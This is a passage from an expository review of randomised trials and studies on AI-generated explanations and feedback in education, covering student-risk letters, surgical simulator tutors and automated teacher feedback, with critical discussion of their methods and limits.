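Explanations can also disagree because they come from different attribution methods. In her thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), Vinitra Swamy compared five methods and found that they systematically disagreed about the same students and models. Expert educators thought the explanations were useful for deciding what to do, but couldn't agree on which to trust.

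*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a stricter way to write the text. Its predictive model estimates how much taking advanced mathematics at school would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. In one example, the average effect is 22.89 percentage points, and adding the contributions of six factors gives exactly the student's own estimate, 21.50. For every factor it cites, the language model must state the student's value and the signed contribution, and it may interpret them only with phrases from a small pool derived from the fitted model. A rule like this should stop it from writing "high engagement" beside a low figure.

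Estimating an action's effect also suits advice better than estimating risk, provided the estimate is sound. The sample text still includes a sentence about the student's below-average socio-economic status, which raises the expected benefit but isn't something the student can act on.

### What 114 students preferred

To test the letters, Swamy and colleagues recruited 114 students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked the participants to imagine taking the three courses and to read the texts as descriptions of their own performance, though the texts described six real students. Each text came with a chart. Participants saw four texts at a time, three from iLLuMinaTE and one written from a fixed template around the output of LIME, CEM or MC-LIME, and chose their favourite. They preferred iLLuMinaTE 89.52% of the time.

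That figure should be compared with 75%, the share iLLuMinaTE would have received if participants had picked at random, because it produced three of the four options. Participants still clearly preferred it, since they chose the template only about 10% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. But the template was a weak comparison. It referred to "this student", used feature names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions" and offered little advice beyond improving on the listed behaviours. Participants may have preferred iLLuMinaTE because it addressed the student as "you" and made suggestions, regardless of what they thought of its explanations.

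The contrastive letters also scored higher for usefulness, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.59 for the templates. The theories made no significant difference to the ratings, and the version that only told the language model to think step by step did about as well as the rest.

The records belonged to other people, so participants couldn't notice when a letter was inaccurate. A real student would know whether they had worked hard in week 5. The instructions also encouraged trust by describing the predictive model as "over 90% accurate", although its balanced accuracy reached that level in only one of the three courses.

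### Grades from a simulation

Swamy and colleagues then asked participants what they would do the following week, based on the text they preferred. They most often chose, from ten possible actions, to study more regularly (200 responses) or attempt more problems (147). Only ten responses were for solving quizzes faster. For each choice, a program raised the matching features in the student's record for week 6, and a second neural network, trained on six weeks of data, predicted the result again. Predicted performance rose by an average of 13.5% when the letters came from LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. Among the theories, contrastive letters had the largest average rise, 28.2%.

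These gains are simulated; no student studied more regularly or solved an extra problem to produce them. The simulation assumes that people do what they say they will, and that doing it has the effect the network predicts. The second assumption is the bigger problem, because the network that scored the actions had the same design as the one behind the advice and was trained on the same courses. If good students tend to do something that doesn't itself improve results, and both networks treat it as a cause, the simulation will still show a gain from doing it.

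In an invented course, 100 students are well prepared, of whom 70% pass, and 100 are badly prepared, of whom 10% pass. The optional problems teach nothing, but 80 of the well-prepared students attempt them and only 20 of the others do. Of the 100 students who attempt the problems, 56 + 2 = 58 pass. Of the 100 who don't, 14 + 8 = 22 pass. A model whose only input is whether a student attempted the problems will predict a 58% chance of passing for those who did and 22% for those who didn't. Feedback based on this model will recommend the problems, and a simulation will show a gain of 36 percentage points from attempting them, even though the real gain is zero.

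Practice problems surely teach something in most courses, so the true effect of the letters may well be positive, but the simulation can't measure it. MC-LIME's lead is also to be expected given the circularity, because MC-LIME looks for the smallest changes that flip a network's prediction. Swamy and colleagues suggest the same reason for its success and call for a larger study, since the simulation used only six students' records.

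### When students took a test

Hur, Lee and colleagues, in *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students*, measured learning directly. In their 2022 experiment, 73 students with little or no background in statistics had up to an hour to study 12 short topics online, with a test before and after. A model trained on 58 earlier students predicted each student's final score from their first test, quiz scores and reading times. After 30, 40 and 50 minutes, the program computed SHAP values and recommended the topic with the most negative one. Part of one student's table looked like this:

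| Input | Value | SHAP value (points on the final test) |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 50% | +2.5 |
| Reading time, topic 6 | 658 seconds | +3.7 |
| Reading time, topic 7 | 0 seconds | −3.9 |
| Reading time, topic 8 | 0 seconds | −6.2 |

The program would tell this student to study topic 8 and explain that the recommendation came from a prediction of their test score. The comparison group received advice based on a simple rule, which was to read a topic they hadn't opened yet or, if they had opened them all, to return to the one they had spent the least time on.

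Hur and colleagues expected the SHAP group to learn more, but its scores rose by 10.9 points out of 100, compared with 18.0 for the simple-rule group. The difference is a little less than one question on a 12-question test, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). The result therefore doesn't establish that the rule was better, but it doesn't support the idea that using attributions to choose advice makes it better either. The model explained only about 26% of the variation in scores, so it was probably too weak to improve on common sense. Both groups received advice, so the trial can't show how much either kind helped compared with none.

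*When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (Chen, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Chen randomly assigned 39 university students, all non-native English speakers, to one of two versions of a learning dashboard, a page of charts about a student's work and progress. The students used it while writing the abstract of a research paper with an AI assistant. Seventeen students saw only charts, with scores for qualities such as logical coherence. The other 22 could also click on a score to read the reasoning that the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced when it assigned the score.

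The group that received explanations and the group that didn't wrote about equally good abstracts, scoring 15.7 and 14.9 points out of 21 (p = .520). But on a ten-question test about how to write abstracts, the group with explanations scored 90.0% and the other 81.8% (p = .026). Chen concludes that explaining the feedback led to deeper learning.

The test result fits that conclusion, but the two dashboards differed in more than the explanation. The fuller one also suggested improvements and let students ask follow-up questions or dispute a score. Any of these differences could have produced the gain, which was less than one question. The explanations also told students what a good abstract needs, which was part of what the test covered. Students may have learned from that writing advice rather than from knowing why the AI gave a particular score. Chen reports no pretest, and the groups were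 small, so some of the difference may have existed before the task.

### Explanations that teach the wrong lesson

If students learn from explanations, they can also learn mistakes from wrong ones. In *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) examine this risk in AI tools that explain the errors in language learners' own sentences. A learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb needs a different explanation depending on whether they didn't know the form, misunderstood the context or overlooked the agreement between subject and verb.

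Suppose a learner writes "She go to work yesterday", and the tool replies, "Remember that after 'she', the verb needs an -s." The reply is clear, friendly and true of the present tense. The learner changes the sentence to "She goes to work yesterday", which is still wrong, and may now believe that adding the -s fixed it.

Another of their examples is a job application with perfect grammar but a tone far too informal for an employer. A tool that checks only grammar might explain why every sentence is correct, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that the application is ready to send.

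Knight and colleagues point out that the learners who receive flawed explanations are the least likely to know enough to spot the flaw, and that teachers often miss it too. A tool makes this worse when it presents one diagnosis as certain though several are plausible. Correct explanations can also fail if there are too many, because a learner corrected on every slip can't tell which ones matter. Knight and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes withhold the answer, for instance by telling learners that a paragraph contains three agreement errors and asking them to find the errors.

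Their list of failures comes from research on teaching and from preliminary tests of leading AI models. They give no figures for how often each failure occurs or how much it harms learners' English. Their benchmark covers only single exchanges, so it can't yet detect a misconception that builds up over weeks of lessons.

### On real courses

Universities are interested in sending such messages. Addington (2026) proposed using feature attributions to write "recourse" messages, which give students at risk of dropping out specific steps to take. Addington presented the proposal, *From Prediction to Persuasion*, at a September 2026 session for EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. But no field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given students explanations of their own risk predictions and then measured grades or retention.

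Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, came fairly close. They trained models on one semester of an undergraduate course and used them to flag students in the next. Feedback experts designed the emails sent to the flagged students to strengthen their relationship with the instructor. Within two weeks, more than 30% of these students had visited learning activities they hadn't visited before. Some would have done so anyway as the course moved on, and the visits don't show that their grades improved. Only about 9% of the flagged students answered a survey. Those who did were generally satisfied, but they probably didn't include the students who had stopped reading their email.

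The record of learning dashboards is a reason for caution. At a February 2025 webinar of the Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR, 2025), reviewers reported a lack of evidence that dashboards had improved students' performance. None of the studies they reviewed was a properly randomised trial with enough participants, and most reported small or negligible effects. In other, larger randomised trials on real courses, dashboards have led students to do more online or to pay for a certificate, but have not improved their grades.

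A trial of the explanation would need at least three groups of flagged students, assigned at random. One would receive only the usual support, the second would also receive sensible general advice, and the third would receive the usual support plus advice based on the model's reasons. Without the second group, a university that saw grades rise couldn't tell whether the model's reasons had helped or whether general advice would have worked just as well.

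## Coaching trainee surgeons from a model of expertise

Testing whether feedback helps people learn is much easier on a surgical simulator than in a university course, because the simulator records every instrument movement and a trainee can repeat the same operation several times in one session. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal used a simulator to build two AI tutors and tested them in randomised trials published in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

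In the simulated operation, the trainee removes a brain tumour using an ultrasonic aspirator in the dominant hand and bipolar forceps in the other. The aspirator breaks up the tumour and sucks it away, while the forceps lift tissue and seal bleeding vessels. The aim is to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to the healthy brain as possible.

### From a classifier to an instruction

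*The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier tutor, which has the same name. The researchers recorded 50 people performing the operation. The 28 labelled as skilled were neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents (doctors in the later years of specialist training). The 22 novices were junior residents and medical students. From 270 measurements of each performance, an algorithm picked four that together separated the groups well. A linear support vector machine, a model that sorts cases into two classes, then learned a weight for each of the four measurements and a constant called the bias.

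Each input is a z-score, which is the trainee's measurement minus the average for the training data, divided by the standard deviation. The model classifies the trainee as skilled if the output is positive and as a novice if it is negative. The researchers tested the model on each person in turn after training it on the other 49. It classified 46 of the 50 correctly and misclassified four novices as skilled.

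To produce feedback, the tutor multiplies each z-score by its weight. A positive product pushes the output towards "skilled" and earns the trainee praise. A negative product pushes it towards "novice" and triggers an instruction. Here are the real weights with the z-scores of an invented trainee:

| Measurement | Weight | Her z-score | Product | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum force with the forceps | −0.6002 | +1.2 | −0.720 | Instruction |
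| Bleeding rate | −0.5106 | +0.3 | −0.153 | Instruction |
| Distance between the instrument tips | −1.4902 | −0.5 | +0.745 | Praise |
| Acceleration of the forceps | −0.2710 | −0.4 | +0.108 | Praise |

The trainee presses harder than average and causes slightly more bleeding, but she keeps her instruments close together and moves the forceps smoothly. Because the model's weights for all four measurements are negative, she always receives praise for a below-average measurement.

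These products of weights and z-scores are feature attributions. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, as long as the calculation doesn't adjust the other inputs. A z-score is that difference in standard deviations, so each product is a SHAP value and the bias is the baseline. The feedback is therefore more faithful to the model than most explanations of a neural network can be.

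It is still incomplete because it leaves out the bias. The trainee's good tip distance almost exactly cancels her excessive force with the forceps, and her four products add up to −0.02, so the bias determines her classification. If the bias were +0.1, the tutor's first screen would rate her as slightly more likely to be skilled than not, and the next would show her two faults. Mirchi and colleagues acknowledge that one very good measurement can outweigh several bad ones, and they rely on the separate messages to reveal this.

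A trainee can also earn praise while still well short of a typical surgeon. The cutoff between praise and instruction is a z-score of zero, which is the average of everyone in the training data, and 22 of those 50 people were novices. Mirchi and colleagues nevertheless describe the feedback as a comparison with expert benchmarks.

### Safety before the largest weight

The tutor starts with forceps force and bleeding because the experienced neurosurgeons whom Mirchi and colleagues asked considered safety more important than movement. Programs that turn attributions into text usually start with the largest attribution, which here would have been tip distance, with a weight about two and a half times the next largest. Only trainees who pass on both force and bleeding go on to tip distance and acceleration, and the others repeat the operation. The invented trainee would get her two instructions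 and try again before receiving any praise for her tip distance.

The surgeons were right to overrule the ranking, because a weight reflects how well a measurement distinguishes surgeons from novices, not how much a mistake harms the patient. Novices may let their instruments drift apart more consistently than they cause heavy bleeding, but heavy bleeding does more harm.

None of the model's four measurements rewards removing the tumour, and reordering the lessons doesn't fix that. A student who held the forceps still beside the aspirator and barely touched anything would do well on all four. Mirchi and colleagues raise this danger when they ask whether such a tutor makes people more skilled or shows them how to "cheat" the algorithm. But their tutor gives more guidance than a bare instruction to press less hard, because each measurement comes with a video of a skilled surgeon.

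### The AI tutor against remote instructors

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 medical students to three groups. Each student performed five practice operations of five minutes each, with five minutes between them, and then a more realistic 13-minute operation. Between operations, 23 students received feedback from the Virtual Operative Assistant. Another 24 received it from one of two senior residents, who watched the screen remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic and chose their advice from a prepared list. The remaining 23 received no feedback and used the time to reflect and set their own goals.

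To measure performance, the researchers used the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), a neural network also developed at McGill, which scored each operation every 0.2 seconds from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Surgeons who didn't know which group each student was in also rated videos of the realistic operation on OSATS, a standard seven-point scale.

| | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
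|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score, end of practice | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Surgeons' overall rating, realistic operation | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

The instructors' teaching did not appear to improve their students' ICEMS scores. On the realistic operation, the AI tutor's students again scored 0.53 higher than the instructors' students. But the surgeons' overall ratings of the AI tutor's group did not differ significantly from their ratings of either other group.

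Fazlollahi and colleagues give a plausible reason for the conflict. ICEMS used 16 measurements, including the four that the AI tutor taught. The instructors, who didn't know what those measurements were, taught the six categories of the OSATS scale. Each group therefore had an advantage on one of the two tests. The AI tutor's students also improved on eight ICEMS measurements that the tutor hadn't taught, but this doesn't show that they operated better overall than the instructors' students.

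The instructors were also at a disadvantage, since they couldn't stand beside the student or take the instruments to demonstrate. Afterwards, 22 of the 23 students who had used the AI tutor said they wanted to learn from both an AI and a human expert.

### Safer hands, but slower ones

A year later, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) used the same recordings to examine what else the AI tutor had changed. The researchers compared the tutor's 23 students with the 23 who had received no feedback, and both groups with 14 neurosurgeons. Of 180 measurements, 62 changed significantly in the AI tutor's group between the first and last practice operations. Ten of these also changed in the group without feedback, leaving 52 that changed significantly only in the tutored group. The researchers didn't correct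 for the number of tests. About nine of the 180 would have come out as significant even if nothing had changed, so chance may explain some of the 52 changes, but not most of them.

By the end, the AI tutor's students damaged less healthy tissue than the students without feedback and matched the surgeons' benchmark. But their dominant hand had become slower, which took its speed further from the surgeons' range. Unlike the students without feedback, they did not remove tumour faster with practice. The final gap in removal rate between the two groups was about a third of the surgeons' average rate.

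The tutor never told students to slow the dominant hand. They held the forceps in the other hand, and three of the four measurements concerned the forceps or the distance between the instruments. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that consciously controlling one hand may change how the other moves. A simpler explanation is that students who were repeatedly told to press and accelerate less became cautious in everything they did. The same caution may also be why they damaged less healthy tissue.

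A slow, careful beginner may be easier to train further than a fast, careless one, and surgeons had rated these students' economy of movement above that of the students without feedback. Worryingly, the main score, ICEMS, did not reveal the losses and had risen sharply for these same students in the 2022 trial. The researchers found the losses only because they examined measurements that they had never set out to teach.

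### A voice during the operation

The Virtual Operative Assistant comments only after an operation. ICEMS can also coach during one, using six neural networks that run in parallel. One produces the expertise score, and the other five each track one aspect of the operation: the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the risk of bleeding, the distance between the instrument tips, the force on the forceps and the force on the aspirator. They estimate what an expert would do at that moment. If the trainee differs from the expert level by more than one standard deviation for at least a second, the system counts an error and a synthetic voice reads a prepared sentence. When several errors occur together, the system gives priority to injury and bleeding.

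This message is a different kind from the Virtual Operative Assistant's. It compares the trainee with an expert but doesn't explain the expertise score, which comes from a separate network. However, the system can tell trainees to do either more or less of something. It has six sentences for five measurements because forceps force has two, one for telling trainees to press harder and one for telling them to press less hard.

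*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared this system with in-person teachers. The analysis covered 97 students, who again performed five practice operations and a realistic one. The first practice operation had no live feedback. During the next four, 33 students heard the AI voice and 32 had a senior resident beside them. After each practice operation, the AI group watched short clips of their own errors, while the residents talked with their students and could demonstrate on the simulator. The other 32 students received no live feedback and, after each operation, saw only how their scores compared with expert benchmarks. The residents didn't see the AI's measurements.

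On the fifth practice operation, the AI group's ICEMS score was 0.33 higher than that of the residents' students. But the voice was still correcting the AI group on the same things that ICEMS measures. On the realistic operation, when no one had help, the average scores were −0.23 for the AI group, −0.26 for the residents' students and −0.34 for those who only saw their scores. These differences were not significant. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the harder task needed more students or more practice to show an effect, and think it less likely that the skills failed to carry over. Alternatively, much of the AI group's lead in practice may have come from following the spoken corrections and disappeared when they stopped.

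The residents' students got worse in some ways. They pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, and their risk of injuring tissue rose. Yilmaz and colleagues point out that an instructor can't see how much force a student is applying, and may neglect one hand while watching the other. This is a good reason to give teachers the measurements, however one interprets the overall scores.

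Two surgeons who didn't know which group each student was in rated the realistic operation at 4.30 out of 7 for the AI group and 4.11 for the students taught by residents, with no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of teaching were equally good, because the surgeons barely agreed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.26 and a kappa of 0.02, where 0 means exact agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference, although the AI group was still rated above the students who had only seen their scores.

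The correlation between ICEMS scores and the surgeons' ratings was even lower, at 0.22, so either measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. That is far too little to replace a surgeon's judgement with the score, although Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the two might be used interchangeably.

### The same errors, delivered in three ways

In both trials, the AI and the human teachers differed in the information they had and in how they gave it, so when the AI group did better, either difference could have been the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, a trial published in August 2025, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues separated the two by using ICEMS to detect everyone's errors.

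The researchers randomly assigned 88 medical students to three groups and analysed 87, excluding one because of a technical fault. In the AI-voice group (30 students), the system read its feedback aloud. In the reading group (29), coloured indicators showed a resident which error had occurred, and the resident read out the system's exact words. In the rephrasing group (28), a resident saw the same indicators but could choose what to say.

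Each student performed six practice operations and then the realistic one in a single 90-minute session. The first practice operation set a baseline, with average scores between −0.55 and −0.60. Feedback came only during practice operations two to five, so the sixth and the realistic operation tested what the students could do alone. The table shows differences in ICEMS score.

| | Feedback during it? | Reading minus AI voice | Rephrasing minus AI voice | Rephrasing minus reading |
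|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth practice operation | Yes | 0.23 | 0.26 | Not significant |
| Sixth practice operation | No | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Realistic operation | No | Not significant | 0.20 | 0.18 |

On the fifth practice operation, students did better with a resident than with the synthetic voice, even when the resident read the same words aloud. Perhaps they paid more attention to a person. But once the resident stopped speaking, the group that had heard a resident read those words was no longer significantly ahead of the AI-voice group, and on the realistic operation it scored −0.32 against the AI-voice group's −0.35.

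In their invited commentary, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman conclude that "delivery matters" and include the realistic operation among the reading group's successes. The trial supports them only on the fifth practice operation. A human voice seems to have helped students follow instructions, but there is no sign that it helped them learn.

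Only the rephrasing group kept an advantage without help, scoring −0.14 on the realistic operation. The operation was harder than the task the students had practised, so the result is evidence of transfer. All three groups still scored below zero, which is not surprising after 20 minutes of coached practice.

It is harder to explain why the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly on the sixth practice operation. That operation repeated the task the students had just practised, so it was the simplest test of learning. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the groups still differed on the realistic operation, which came later and lasted more than twice as long.

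With only 28 to 30 students in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference, so the lack of significance doesn't mean that the groups were equal. Among the separate measurements, the rephrasing group had lower scores for bleeding and injury risk than the AI-voice group on the sixth operation. The students had probably learned something, though less than the fifth operation suggests. The advantage over the reading group on the realistic operation was barely significant (p = .049).

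### Fewer corrections, and more frustration

Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues analysed the same 87 students again in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (November 2025). They counted 1,464 instructions in the AI-voice group, 1,183 in the reading group and 728 in the rephrasing group, or about 49, 41 and 26 per student over the four coached operations. Students received instructions only when ICEMS detected an error, so a lower count means fewer errors. The rephrasing group already received significantly fewer instructions than the AI-voice group during the first coached operation, and it was the only group whose count fell significantly as the session went on.

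The groups differed most on bleeding. By the fifth operation, students in the AI-voice group were receiving about eight times as many bleeding instructions as those in the rephrasing group. The system's sentence for this error was "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance," which names a goal but doesn't tell the student how to reach it. A resident who was free to rephrase it could have told the student which vessel to seal or when to stop and use the forceps. Neither paper reports what the resident said, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the exact words helped so little even when a human read them.

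The groups did not differ significantly in the force they applied with the forceps. Force was the only measurement for which the system could tell students either that they were applying too much or that they were applying too little. Davidovic and colleagues suggest that hearing both corrections helped students in every group find the right amount. If so, better-worded feedback from the system could provide some of the benefit of a human teacher.

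Students' feelings about the session favoured the AI voice. Afterwards, the rephrasing group reported more emotions such as frustration and fear than the AI-voice group, by 0.42 on a seven-point scale, and found the material more mentally demanding. Giglio and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and now suggest that such emotions may support learning in some circumstances. The trial can't show whether the frustration helped or merely came with more demanding advice.

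### When the coach also keeps the score

Both main outcomes of the 2025 trial were ICEMS scores, and no surgeon rated the videos. The same system was therefore used to determine when students needed correcting and to measure how much they had improved.

The overlap is less of a problem here than in the earlier trials, where the AI groups practised for the ICEMS test and the human teachers' students did not, which biased the comparison. In 2025, the same system chose the errors for all three groups, so the overlap can't easily explain why one group beat another. It still limits what the result shows, because all three groups were learning to do what ICEMS rewards, and the rephrasing group may simply have learned that best.

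The simulator also records forces, distances and volumes, which allow a partial check that doesn't depend on the ICEMS network's score. On the sixth operation, the rephrasing group pressed on the aspirator with an average force of 0.08 newtons, compared with 0.14 in the AI-voice group and 0.12 in the reading group. On the realistic operation, its force was again lower than the AI-voice group's, at 0.08 newtons compared with 0.12. This lasting change in technique is the best evidence in either paper that the students learned a physical skill.

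ICEMS gave the rephrasing group lower scores than the AI-voice group for the risk of bleeding and of injury to healthy tissue during the realistic operation. But Davidovic and colleagues found no significant difference in the simulated patient's blood loss or the rate at which students removed healthy tissue. Blood loss varies widely between students, so a real difference may have gone undetected. Still, the lower risk scores do not show that the rephrasing group did less harm.

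Neither paper reports how much tumour the students removed, which is a serious omission after the 2023 findings. The aspirator removes the tumour, so a student who presses it more gently may be operating more safely or just more slowly. Yilmaz and colleagues had already warned that trainees could handle their instruments correctly without removing enough tumour, and that the amount removed counted for little in either ICEMS or the surgeons' rating scale.

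### One resident and one session

One resident, a co-author of the paper, taught all 28 students in the rephrasing group, while two other residents taught the reading group. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of rephrasing from the effect of that resident, who may be a better teacher. Adding more students would not solve this if the same resident taught the whole rephrasing group. Several residents would each have to teach both ways, with students randomly assigned to one or the other.

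The groups also differed slightly in prior experience. Five of the 28 students in the rephrasing group had used a virtual-reality surgical simulator before (though not this one), compared with one of the 30 in the AI-voice group. This probably mattered little, since the groups' baseline scores were almost equal. But the comparison on the realistic operation, unlike those on the practice operations, did not adjust for baseline scores.

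Another limit is that the trial by Giglio and colleagues had no group taught by a human without AI data, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that giving human teachers AI data improves learning. It does show that the system did better with a human who could rephrase its messages. The 2024 trial included residents who taught without AI data, but its students also had feedback after each operation, so scores from the two trials can't fairly be compared.

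Finally, the students performed all seven operations within 90 minutes, and nobody tested them again. The last two operations measured what they could do without help, but only a few minutes after the help ended. Skills can fade within days, and the teaching method that works best in the first hour does not always lead to the best retention. The participants were also medical students in their preparatory, first or second year, not surgeons in training, and none of them operated on a real patient.

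### Follow-up studies

Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, searched for trials of this kind published up to August 2025 and could pool only four, with 268 participants. Surgeons' ratings were 0.20 points higher with AI tutoring, but the researchers have little confidence in this figure because it depends mainly on one study with a high risk of bias. ICEMS scores did not differ significantly. The review combines systems that replace an instructor with systems that give an instructor data, so its averages are of little use for judging either kind. The researchers conclude that the evidence doesn't support replacing human instructors, and that combining them with AI still needs proper testing.

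TrialX, a website that lists clinical trials, describes another study the McGill group has under way, in which ICEMS pauses the operation after an error and shows a video of an expert. The pause would give students time to take in the correction, and the video would show them what to do instead. Giglio and colleagues also report that they are preparing studies with neurosurgical residents and with animal brains, which would show whether the skills carry over from virtual to real tissue.

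*Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*, a November 2025 paper, describes a system that identifies the instrument, the action and the tissue in a video of surgery, and passes the results to GPT-4o only when it is confident in them. GPT-4o then writes a comment in the style of a human trainer. The researchers score each comment from 1 to 5 by how closely it matches what the real trainer said at that moment. This scoring guards against invented advice, but it doesn't show whether the trainee learns anything from the comment.

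*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) comes closer to explaining what makes one way of correcting a trainee better than another, which the 2025 trial left open. It uses a language model to rate 4,200 comments that surgeons made in the operating room for qualities such as clarity and urgency. Earlier methods classified comments only by their content, and the new ratings better predicted whether trainees changed what they were doing. This doesn't prove that clear or urgent wording caused the change. Surgeons may speak most urgently about the most obvious errors, which trainees would have corrected anyway.

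## Showing teachers how they respond to students

Most of what a teacher does in a lesson is talk. An experienced coach can observe lessons and give advice, but only about 40% of American schools give teachers access to a coach in maths or reading. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper substitute called M-Powering Teachers, which analyses a recording of a lesson and gives the teacher feedback on a private web page. The feedback is mainly about *uptake*, which means building on what a student has just said, for instance by rephrasing it or asking a question about it.

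### From a recording to a web page

After an online class, a commercial speech-recognition service transcribes the recording for about a dollar an hour. Software removes names and labels the speakers "Teacher", "Student 1" and so on. One model then scores the teacher's replies for uptake, and another picks out the teacher's questions. The page is ready within two to four days, before the next class.

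| Part of the page | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How much the teacher and the students talked | A statistic from the recording's timestamps |
| How often the teacher built on a student's idea | A statistic that counts a model's classifications |
| Exchanges from the teacher's own lesson | Real speech that a model selected |
| Full transcript | Output of the speech-recognition model |
| Introduction, advice, links and questions for reflection | Fixed text, the same for every teacher |

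The page is a performance summary, and no language model writes any of it. However, its main figure is only as accurate as the model that produces it.

### How a program recognises uptake

Suppose a student says, "I added 30 to 70." A teacher could answer "Okay" to almost any remark, but "Where did the 70 come from?" makes sense only after a remark like this one. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) based a measure on that difference. They took 259,000 exchanges from maths lessons, online tutoring and phone calls, and matched each remark with its real reply and three random replies from other exchanges. They then trained a language model to tell the real replies from the random ones.

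For a remark s and a reply t, the model outputs f(s, t), its estimate of the probability that t really followed s. Training adjusts the model to minimise

loss = −log f(s, t) − average of log(1 − f(s, t′))

where t′ is a random reply. A model that gives the real reply 0.9 and the random ones 0.2 has a loss of 0.33. One that can't tell them apart and gives them all 0.5 has a loss of 1.39. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the recordings already show which reply was real.

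M-Powering Teachers uses f(s, t) as the uptake score for new exchanges. It skips student remarks of fewer than five words, which offer little to build on, and counts a reply as uptake if the score is above 0.8.

To check the measure, the researchers had experienced teachers and classroom observers rate 2,246 exchanges as low, mid or high in uptake, with three raters for each. The model's scores correlated at 0.54 with the average ratings, while a single rater's judgements correlated at 0.47 with the average of the other two. The model therefore agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another, partly because experts don't agree very well about uptake. At the 0.8 cutoff the measure's precision is about 0.62, so experts would reject nearly four in ten of the replies it counts as uptake.

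### Raising the score by echoing

A much cruder measure, the share of the student's words that the teacher repeats (leaving out words like "the"), did almost as well. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.52. A teacher could therefore probably raise the uptake score by echoing students ("Okay, you added 30 to 70") and moving on. Echoing shows that the teacher is listening, but it doesn't require the student to do anything more.

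The model also wasn't trained to judge whether a reply is correct or kind. "You should never add 30 to 70" is bad mathematics, but it would probably score well because it would suit so few other student remarks.

The page counts and displays only uptake that comes with a question, which gives some protection against echoing. The outcome measure in the trials doesn't appear to have this requirement, so the researchers also tracked questions and repetition separately. Instructors on a programming course asked more questions after seeing the feedback, and their repetition of students' words did not rise significantly. In a second trial, research mentors repeated students' words 6% more often, while a similar rise in their questions was not significant. Some of the mentors' improvement in uptake may therefore have been echoing.

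The trials relied on automated measures, though human observers could have settled the question by rating the lessons. The surgical trials in which the coaching system also scored the students have the same weakness.

### Examples without reasons

M-Powering Teachers doesn't explain its model to teachers. They can see that "Where did the 70 come from?" counted as uptake, but not what score it received or which words contributed to that score. They have to infer what the model counts as uptake from a few examples, and they may get it wrong.

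The feedback also includes only favourable examples. Demszky and Hill (*The NCTE Transcripts*, 2022) note that such feedback can be effective, but it doesn't show teachers the student remarks they should have followed up. Teachers can object to a highlighted exchange that isn't uptake, but they won't notice good replies that the model missed unless they read the whole transcript.

A feature attribution would probably not help teachers much. For the reply "Where did the 70 come from?", it might well assign most of the weight to "70", the only word the reply shares with the student's remark. The feedback "this counted because you repeated '70'" would then be faithful to the model but poor advice about teaching. Teachers want to know how they are doing, and they can't learn that from why the model counted a reply. Telling them that experts would reject nearly four in ten of the counted replies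 would be more useful, because teachers would then take small changes in the count less seriously.

### Three randomised trials

The group first tested the M-Powering Teachers tool on Code in Place, a free online programming course where each volunteer instructor teaches about ten students. *M-Powering Teachers* (Demszky and Liu, 2023) reports a later test on Polygence, a company that pairs high school students with research mentors. Demszky discloses a financial relationship with the company.

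The third trial took place in ordinary schools and used different feedback. For *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues worked with TeachFX, a company whose phone app records lessons and reports on them. They added feedback on *focusing questions*, which press students to explain their thinking, such as "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" rather than "What is the slope of this line?"

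| | Programming course | One-to-one mentoring | School classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring 2021 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
| Teachers | Volunteers, mostly with little teaching experience | Mostly graduate students | Maths and science teachers in Utah |
| Sample | 1,136 randomised, 918 analysed | 414 | 523 randomised, 224 analysed |
| Comparison group | Access to the same page, but no email reminders | No feedback | TeachFX's usual feedback |
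| Opened the feedback at least once | 71%, against 18% in the comparison group | 84% | 76% opened an email, 43% viewed the page in the app |
| Uptake | +7% | +9% | No significant change |
| Focusing questions | Not reported | Not reported | +20% |
| Balance of talk | No significant change | Mentors talked 5% less | No significant change |

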